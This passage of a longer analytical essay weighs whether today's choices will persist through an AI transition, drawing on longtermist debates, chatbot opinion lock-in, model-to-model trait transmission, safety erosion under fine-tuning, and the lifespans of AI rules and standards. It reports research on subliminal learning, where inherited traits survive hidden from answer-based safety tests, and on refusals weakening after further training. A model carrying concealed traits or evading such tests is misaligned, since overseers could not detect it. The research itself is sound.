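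Still, the example partly answers the worry that nobody can deliberately influence the far future. MacAskill distinguishes a pivotal time from an influential one. A hunter-gatherer who could have shaped all of history, but had no way to know it, lived at a pivotal time without being influential. The founders fall somewhere in between. They knew nothing about AI, but they built an institution to carry certain values forward, and they didn't need to foresee which technology would make it powerful. The settlers whose property rights proved beneficial under industrialization were less deliberate, since they mostly wanted those rights for themselves.

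The founders' choices, though, had to last a long time to affect any AI transition. At a hazard of 1% a year, only 8% of choices made 250 years before the transition would still have an effect when it came, compared with 86% of those made 15 years before it. So, other things being equal, a choice made today is about ten times as likely to last until the transition as one the founders made.

### Whether this is an unusually influential time

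One reason to think people alive now have unusual influence is that they live close to the transition. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", and that humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if it acted wisely in the next few centuries. MacAskill opened the current debate in 2019 with a blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, which separates this claim from longtermism, since someone can believe the far future matters most and still think later people will be better placed to improve it.

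In the paper that followed, MacAskill defines how influential a time is as the expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. He then asks whether we are among the most influential people ever, say the top million. If a trillion trillion people are to come, and we treat ourselves as randomly drawn from everyone who will ever live, the starting probability is one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion to come, it is one in 100 million.

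Raising that prior to one in ten requires evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance, the ratio is about three. MacAskill saw only informal arguments for the hinge claim, so he thought it much more likely that the reasoning contained an error than that the claim was true. He gives the example of Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rest of China because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The Qin dynasty fell about 15 years after it unified China, but the model of a single empire lasted for about two thousand years, so Li Si may have been less deluded than the example implies.

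Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, found a mistake in reasoning from the average size of the future. If $N$ is the number of people to come, in millions, the chance of being among the million most influential is $1/N$. When $N$ is uncertain, the right figure is the average of $1/N$, which is far larger than one divided by the average of $N$. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the starting probability is at least $0.1/7{,}700$, or one in 77,000, which is 13 orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion.

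The arithmetic is right, but all of the gain comes from futures in which humanity dies out soon, so no later people can be more influential. The argument therefore supports concern about extinction more than belief in an AI bottleneck. If trillions of trillions of people inherit whatever the transition settled, the starting probability is as tiny as before.

Karnofsky's *The "most important century" blog post series* supports the bottleneck view more directly. It argues that even if humanity takes another 100,000 years to start spreading through the galaxy, we are still among the first of a vast number of people. By a conservative count, about 100 billion people have lived so far. If a trillion trillion are to come, a random draw would land among the first 100 billion only about once in ten trillion times. Anyone who expects such a future must therefore already accept that we are in an extraordinary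 position. If early people also have the most influence, much of the improbability disappears. If the million most influential people were certain to be among the first 100 billion, the starting probability would be one in 100,000, which still leaves a factor of about 11,000 to account for.

MacAskill grants much of this. Civilisation is small and on one planet, so each person's resources are an unusually large part of the total, and the economy is growing unusually fast. Growth of 2% a year for another 10,000 years would produce $10^{19}$ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth must slow down. He thinks these facts make it plausible that the most influential people will live within the next few thousand years, but he doesn't think they show that those people are alive now. He adds that fast change makes long-term plans less reliable, which reduces the advantage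 of thinking far ahead.

His other argument is inductive. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural. We would rather such a person had passed money on to us than spent it trying to improve the far future. Even in 1970, people had not heard of nuclear winter. As knowledge has grown, people have become able to use resources better, so we should expect our successors to use them better than we can.

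But this argument needs a clear line between spending and investing, and Mogensen shows that MacAskill doesn't draw one. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment, yet he seems to count lasting changes in a society's values as direct spending. The bottleneck idea makes this problem worse, because on that view nearly everything that matters before the transition works by changing the people who will be there. Mogensen adds that the induction must compare the good people could do by spending with the good they could do by investing. If both had always risen in step, the upward trend would give no reason to save.

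MacAskill has since changed his mind. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said his scepticism had relied on long-run base rates and stable trends. He had been informally comparing this method with detailed reasoning about how particular things work, and he thinks the detailed reasoning did better on the coronavirus, vaccine timing, solar power and AI. He regretted not testing this formally, and acknowledged that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of short-range prediction, don't share many of his current views.

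Four successes recalled from memory are weak evidence, because failures are easier to forget. His argument about investment is better. Developers are scaling up AI spending from a tiny fraction of the economy to quite a large one, which can happen only once, so the next five to ten years should bring unusually large progress. This gives a reason to single out the present decade over later ones, which his earlier paper said was missing. But while the argument supports an early date for the transition, it is weak evidence about how much the transition will lock in.

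### Spending now or saving

The debate matters most to people who want to help the far future and can choose when to do so. MacAskill calculates that money invested at a real return of 5% a year would grow 17,000-fold in 200 years. If that return is one percentage point above economic growth, the money's share of the world economy would also grow sevenfold. Later people might also use the money more wisely. In his example, someone with a 60% chance of choosing the right project should be willing to lose up to a fifth of a unit of value to pass the money to someone with an 80% chance.

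A bottleneck puts a deadline on this plan, and a 5% return only doubles the money in 15 years. If saved money loses all its influence when the transition comes, waiting a year is worthwhile only if the return exceeds the chance that the transition comes in that year. Astral Codex Ten's forecast rises from 25% by 2027 to 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If AI has not yet reached the forecast level, the implied annual chance is about 5.6% in the first interval and 6.1% in the second. Waiting a year at a 5% return therefore multiplies the money's expected influence by about 0.99, a slight loss, while a 7% return would produce a slight gain.

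This calculation leaves out two effects that could easily be larger. People are learning fast about AI, which favours waiting, but some work needs years to take effect, which favours acting early. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill recalled attending seminars in 2012 and 2013 on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They seemed pie-in-the-sky to him at the time, but he now thinks the work shaped the whole conversation about AI risk. Saving the cost of the seminars and spending it in 2025 could not have bought the same influence.

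Karnofsky's advice in Cold Takes lies between spending and saving. Many actions could make things better or worse, and it is hard to tell which, so he recommends doing whatever is robustly good now and otherwise getting into a better position to act when the time comes. For somebody who believes in the bottleneck, this means saving for a short time, in skills and contacts as well as money. The advice makes much less sense for somebody who expects the decisive moment in a thousand years.

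### One transition or many

The model assumes that the transition happens once and that each effect either survives it or ends. The transition might instead be gradual, or one of many. If a comparable upheaval came every 50 years and half of all effects survived each one, the upheavals would act like an extra hazard of 1.4% a year. No single upheaval would then be a bottleneck, and it would again make sense to measure decay over a long period, as persistence studies try to do, though the rate would be new.

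People may still be able to change course after the AI transition. MacAskill argued in "Are We Living at the Hinge of History?" that humanity may stay mostly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years. Even if people settled the asteroid belt, a light signal could cross it in an hour, so one group could still influence everyone else. His argument assumed that growth slows, though, and rapid AI progress could lead people to spread to other stars sooner.

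A transition could also be reversible. A later generation might dismantle the AI-run institutions that had fixed the rules, and ideas that had lost their influence might return, as the Egyptian texts did after Champollion deciphered hieroglyphs. In the model, an effect that fails to pass through the transition is lost permanently. This assumption fits a living practice, such as a spoken language, better than an idea preserved in a library.

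Karnofsky argues that this century could matter even if the future stays open. He describes three broad possibilities: governments lock in what they choose, competition leads predictably to a galaxy of aggressive strivers, or the world stays dynamic. If all three are equally likely now and this century decides among them, then even the dynamic outcome would be a lasting result of this century. This is a fair defence of the transition's importance, but it gives less reason to think particular earlier actions matter. In a dynamic world, the openness would last, but the effects of a contract clause or a constitution would still fade.

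The least certain number is $p$. During the Industrial Revolution, the nearest precedent, some inherited advantages vanished while the effects of certain institutions grew. If an effect can grow during the transition, $p$ is its expected size afterwards relative to its size before, and it can exceed one. With the rest of the example unchanged, a $p$ of 0.01 gives an average duration of 18 years, and a $p$ of 0.5 gives 233 years.

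It probably isn't safe to use one value of $p$ for both cases either. Institutions may become almost permanent because a few people get to decide what to keep, in which case less of the past might survive. If $p$ is 0.2 in the ordinary case but 0.02 in the durable one, the average falls from 102 years to 24. Persistence studies can't supply either figure, because nobody has yet made such a decision about the effects they measure.

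Actions unrelated to AI might also have effects that last through the AI transition, by shaping culture. MacAskill has a low view of the opportunities available in 1600, with the possible exception of shaping values that religious institutions then preserved for centuries. A teacher, a novelist or a missionary could influence the people who will one day decide what AI systems enforce. Language models also learn from what people have written, so books could affect an AI's behaviour without anyone planning it.

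A defender of the bottleneck can reply that such influence still passes through the transition, by way of the people and machines involved. But anything that outlasts a period must pass through it, so in this broad form the idea is almost trivial. It has practical force only if few things get through and people can tell in advance which ones. In that case, direct work on AI would deserve most of the attention of anyone who cares about the far future. If culture as a whole gets through, a good school might matter as much as a good AI law, and nobody has shown that it doesn't.

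Some effects last without anyone's support. A species that dies out in 2030 will stay extinct no matter who leads the AI transition, unless someone later can recreate it and wants to.

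## What present AI systems and AI policies show

No one can yet observe how much of the present will persist through a transition to advanced AI. But researchers can already check whether chatbots narrow what their users think about and whether AI models pass traits to later models, and some of the first AI rules and technical standards have ended. Most of this evidence covers less than three years.

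### Chatbots and the ideas of their users

Chatbots learn from what people write, and people pick up opinions from chatbots. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop returns people's own opinions to them as if from an independent source, until a whole population is confident of something false. They call this outcome lock-in, meaning that new evidence can no longer change the belief.

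In their model, one AI adviser and $N-1$ users try to estimate the same quantity. In every round, each user takes a noisy measurement, combines it with the AI's latest estimate and tells the AI the result. The AI then pools what all the users told it. It gives each user's opinion a weight $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the AI's opinion a weight $\lambda_2$, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. Users don't realise that the AI's estimate already contains their own, so they count the same evidence twice. Each trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies the weight of an old opinion by

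$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2.$$

When the value is below 1, old opinions fade and everyone approaches the truth. If it is above 1, early errors grow exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the group settles on a wrong answer. With 100 users, this happens if both weights exceed 0.1.

That threshold looks easy to pass because it assumes that the AI trusts each user as much in a crowd as alone. If the AI counted all its users together as a single voice, $\lambda_1$ would be $1/(N-1)$ and the expression would shrink to $\lambda_2$. Errors would then grow only if people trusted the AI's confidence more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows.

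They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Each copy started with an opinion from a Reddit debating forum, for instance on whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg damaged her legacy by not retiring from the US Supreme Court. Another copy played an expert who read all the opinions and broadcast a summary, and the 100 copies then revised their views. On all four topics, their views ended up clustered near one end of the scale.

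The agents were language models instructed how far to trust the expert, and they received no new facts. Groups that include people may behave differently. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) summarises a story-rewriting experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups kept a better balance of creativity and variety. Another experiment gave preliminary evidence that opinions end up less polarised in mixed networks.

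For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues turned to WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a site that gave free access to OpenAI's models. They used 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over a year. They extracted 5.4 million concepts from these and arranged them in a tree, with general concepts at the top and specific ones at the bottom. If $|T|$ is the size of the tree and $|T_{uv}|$ is the size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly drawn concepts $u$ and $v$, their measure of diversity is

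$$D = 1 - \frac{\log E\bigl[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\bigr]}{\log |T|}.$$

$D$ is 1 if the concepts that people raise are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. The main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5. The clearer result is that the trend in diversity bent downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of one of the models. Most other influences change gradually, so a bend on exactly the date of a switch suggests that the new version contributed to it.

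It doesn't show that the loop was the cause. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users, and it may attract different people. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) gives reason to take the second possibility seriously. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 randomly chosen users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024 and found that individuals hardly changed their habits. The group's behaviour changed about three times as much, because newcomers differed from earlier users. They also compared these users with WildChat's and concluded that WildChat overrepresents skilled, heavy users.

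Qiu and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They ran a separate regression that compared each of the most active 1% of users with themselves over time. All six measures of diversity fell after version updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure was not ($p = 0.07$). This is modest evidence that ideas narrowed after updates in one unusual group of users, and hardly any evidence that the narrowing reinforces itself. Qiu and colleagues call their findings early-stage, and say that AI companies, which could randomise what users see, are best placed to test the cause.

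In a meta-analysis of 19 studies cited in *Doom Researching* (2026), AI use also made people's ideas slightly more alike, especially in tasks with tight constraints. Most such experiments are short, though, and results conflict on whether the effects last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations changed people's judgments of how immoral certain acts were, and that the change persisted. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found a shift towards a more personal focus but describes it as temporary. Neither kind of experiment can give a decay rate over decades.

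The way people use chatbots does seem to persist. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed 140,000 sessions from 7,955 users and found that how users phrased requests formed early and then stabilised. If people's first few conversations set their habits for years, the design of the first chatbot they use could matter more than the design of later ones. But a new kind of interface could make those habits useless.

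### Traits that pass from model to model

Developers increasingly train new models on text that older models wrote. Cloud and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that this can pass on the older model's traits even when the text seems unrelated to them, which they call subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers from its output and trained a "student" copy of the same original model on what remained. The student often acquired the trait.

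van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect but found that it varied a great deal. In the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B, a student that learned from the numbers of a teacher devoted to Donald Trump named him as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a student of an ordinary teacher. For elephants, dogs and tigers, the same procedure made the student less likely to name the animal. The European model Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

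Traits can pass between models through more than number sequences. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can pass through the scores one model gives another's answers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), traits passed through paraphrases that kept the original meaning, though the effect was strong for only two of the five traits tested.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a trait also lasts over many steps. The researchers built three chains of eleven models, each chain with a teacher and ten generations of students. They trained the teachers on text about owls, and every student was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B that learned only from numbers its predecessor had generated. They asked each model to choose an animal, wording the question 20 different ways. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the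 first generation of students in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. The original Qwen never mentioned them in 300 answers.

Between the first and tenth generations, the rate fell by about 10% per generation on average, which gives a half-life of about six generations. But the loss slowed from about 14% per generation in the first half of the chain to 7% in the second. Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted from the original model's in the direction of the owl-loving teachers. By generation ten, this shift was still 57.5% as large as in the teachers. They found that it closely followed a power law, falling by about 7% each time the length of the chain doubled. The table compares their extrapolation with a constant loss of 1.5% per generation, the average over the last five steps.

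| Generation | Trace left if the power law continues | Trace left if 1.5% is lost each generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 58% | 58% |
| 30 | 51% | 42% |
| 100 | 45% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 35% | effectively nothing |

The power law fits the ten generations better, but nothing guarantees that it holds for the next thousand.

A trait can also persist without showing in a model's answers. Qwen normally receives a short standard instruction before each conversation. When Vo and colleagues left it out, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, yet the internal trace was present on every question. When they added a tenth-generation model's internal shift to an untouched copy of Qwen, that copy mentioned owls in about 19% of answers, even without the instruction. A safety test based only on answers could therefore miss an inherited trait.

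These chains are not typical. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because most of their output passed the filter. One teacher trained in the same way answered mostly in words, so almost nothing passed, and its chain lost the trait immediately. All the models used LoRA, which saves computing power by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on this method and disappears when training adjusts the whole model. If so, major developers could avoid it by not using LoRA. Still, the experiments show that a developer can pass on a trait without intending to or noticing.

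### Values under further training

Developers instil values on purpose, and then keep training the model for other reasons. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' stances changed during training by repeatedly asking Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. The first stage, in which a model learns from example answers, largely determined its stances, and did so quickly. One Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was near its peak after 9% of that stage.

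The next stage trains a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Bhatia and colleagues report that it rarely changed the values set earlier, though there were some larger shifts, such as a 27-point rise in supportive answers on climate change under one method. They attribute the stability mainly to the standard datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers express nearly the same values, so training on them doesn't push the model's values in any direction. When they built a dataset in which the two answers expressed different values, the models' stances changed.

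Safety behaviour seems more fragile, and later training can weaken it even without targeting it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a test in which safety-trained models were trained further on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. The share of harmful requests that got past the models' refusals rose from about 2% to 20–60%. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) likewise treats such weakening as a general property of further training on harmless data. But in the first test, mixing 3,000 of the old safety samples into the chemistry material kept the rate at about 2%.

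Whether the timing of training matters depends on the behaviour. Models exposed to the desired values from the start of training still scored higher on tests of values after the chemistry training, but they were no better protected against harmful requests. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites earlier work by Ji and colleagues with a similar finding on values, in which behaviour learned in the first, longest phase of training was much more robust than behaviour added later.

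OpenAI's Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tried to make good behaviour harder to remove by devoting 5% of one training stage to rewarding traits such as honesty and openness to correction (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, 2026). The resulting model did better than a comparable one on 44 of 53 independent tests. When they then trained both models to give bad medical advice, the model rewarded for these traits lost less of its good behaviour. They say they can't yet isolate the cause. The experiment also tested only one round of harmful training, so it doesn't show that a trait would survive years of successive versions.

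This evidence bears on the Pentagon's clause on refusals because it suggests that keeping a model willing to refuse harmful requests may take work each time somebody retrains it, while a model that rarely refuses may stay that way without any work. A rule requiring refusals would then last only as long as somebody kept attending to it.

### The first AI rules and pledges

Governments and companies made most of their AI commitments after 2015, so their durations are short. The table gives eight of these durations as of early October 2026.

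| Rule or pledge | Start | What changed | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14110 on safe AI | October 2023 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | 15 months |
| Original dates for the EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems | August 2024 | The EU postponed them in July 2026 | 2 years |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | September 2023 | Anthropic made it conditional in February 2026 | 2 years 5 months |
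| OpenAI as a pure non-profit | December 2015 | OpenAI added a profit-making arm in March 2019 | 3 years 3 months |
| Google's pledge not to develop AI for weapons | June 2018 | Google dropped it in February 2025 | 6 years 8 months |
| EU ban on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Still in force | 20 months so far |
| Principles on AI from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | May 2019 | Still in force after an update in 2024 | 7 years so far |
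| Pentagon directive on human judgement over autonomous weapons | November 2012 | The department kept the requirement in its 2023 revision | at least 10 years |

Some rules ended without a full reversal. Anthropic had promised to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, but Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In 2019, OpenAI introduced limits on investors' profits, and its non-profit kept control of the profit-making arm. A restructuring in October 2025 removed those limits, but the non-profit kept the power to appoint the board.

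The European Union's AI Act was to impose duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. An amending law called the Omnibus moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to the National Law Review. The same law added to the Act's list of bans.

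The rules that held were easy to keep. The OECD principles are not binding, few European companies wanted to run social scoring, and the Pentagon directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". By contrast, keeping Anthropic's pledge could have made the company fall behind its competitors, and the high-risk duties would have imposed costs on many firms within days. Eight hand-picked cases can't establish a pattern, but the survival of Section 230, which rich companies defend, fits that pattern too.

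The estimated lifespan also depends on which cases are counted. The first four cases in the table ended after about 2.2 years on average. Counting all eight gives five endings in about 35 years of combined exposure, or a hazard of 14% a year and an average lifespan of about seven years. Adding more vague principles to the list would lower the hazard further.

A rule can have effects after it is revoked. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Trump revoked the order, but California's Senate Bill 53, which became law eight months later, uses the same threshold to define the models it covers. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up at about the time of the order, continued under Trump with a new name and a different mission. California's legislators might have picked a similar threshold anyway,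 so it is hard to say how much of this the order caused.

### Standards for AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks by using other software, such as a calendar or a database. Without a common format, connecting ten AI applications to 100 tools could take up to 1,000 connectors. A common format reduces this to 110 adapters, one for each application and each tool. Anthropic published such a format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google and Microsoft announced support within the next two months.

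In December 2025, Anthropic handed MCP to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. By then Anthropic counted more than 10,000 public MCP servers, the programs that give agents tools, and 97 million monthly downloads of its development kits. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same software repeatedly. Still, three of Anthropic's direct competitors adopted MCP within about six months, while governments took years to agree on much looser principles.

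MCP's basic arrangement spread while its details kept changing. The first version had no standard way to check whether an agent was authorised to use a remote tool. The March 2025 version added one, replaced the original method of connecting to remote servers, and let programs send several messages in one batch. The next version, in June, removed batching. MCP sends its messages in JSON-RPC 2.0, a format that dates from 2010 and was not designed for AI.

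Other formats did not last. OpenAI introduced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services, in March 2023 and closed them about a year later. IBM launched a protocol for communication between agents in early 2025 and merged it into Google's rival protocol, Agent2Agent, that August. Anyone who studied only MCP would overestimate how long early agent standards last.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) could become hard to replace because, as with the internet's address format, everyone would have to keep supporting it until everyone else had switched. But a program can support two agent protocols at once, and AI that writes software well could produce thousands of new adapters at low cost. Advanced AI might therefore weaken the mechanism that made older technical standards last.

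### Why these years say little about centuries

Technical choices often persist by default, while pledges take continued effort to keep. A company may be tempted every year to drop a costly pledge, and one board meeting can end it. Many organisations would have to work to drop a shared protocol, but keeping it takes almost no work. A trait that passes through training data persists without any decision, provided that developers keep training models on their predecessors' output. This explains why several policies changed within three years while MCP spread and the owl preference reached a tenth generation. Technical features do not always outlast policies, however, since the refusals faded after the chemistry course and the Pentagon directive has lasted.

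None of this evidence measures durability over centuries. MCP, for example, has lasted just under two years. Even if its hazard were a constant 1.6 a year, which is a half-life of about five months, it would have had about a 5% chance of lasting that long. Its wide adoption makes such a short half-life unlikely, but its age alone is not enough to show that.

Pooling many cases is of limited help. Showing that the hazard is below 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years of combined survival without a failure, such as 300 standards that all lasted ten years. But those standards would all have existed during the same ten years, which might not include a war or financial crisis that would end many of them at once. They would also all be young, so the data would not show whether a standard's hazard rises once its designers retire.

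Model lineages are the exception because their generations are short. Vo and colleagues ran their chains on a single rented processor, so a researcher could follow a trait through a thousand generations without waiting a thousand years. But every model in their chains started from the same copy of Qwen. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, traits passed only between models that shared a starting point or behaved alike, though later work suggests that ordinary language can carry traits further than numbers can. A trait could last a thousand generations in one lineage and still disappear when a developer built a new model from scratch.
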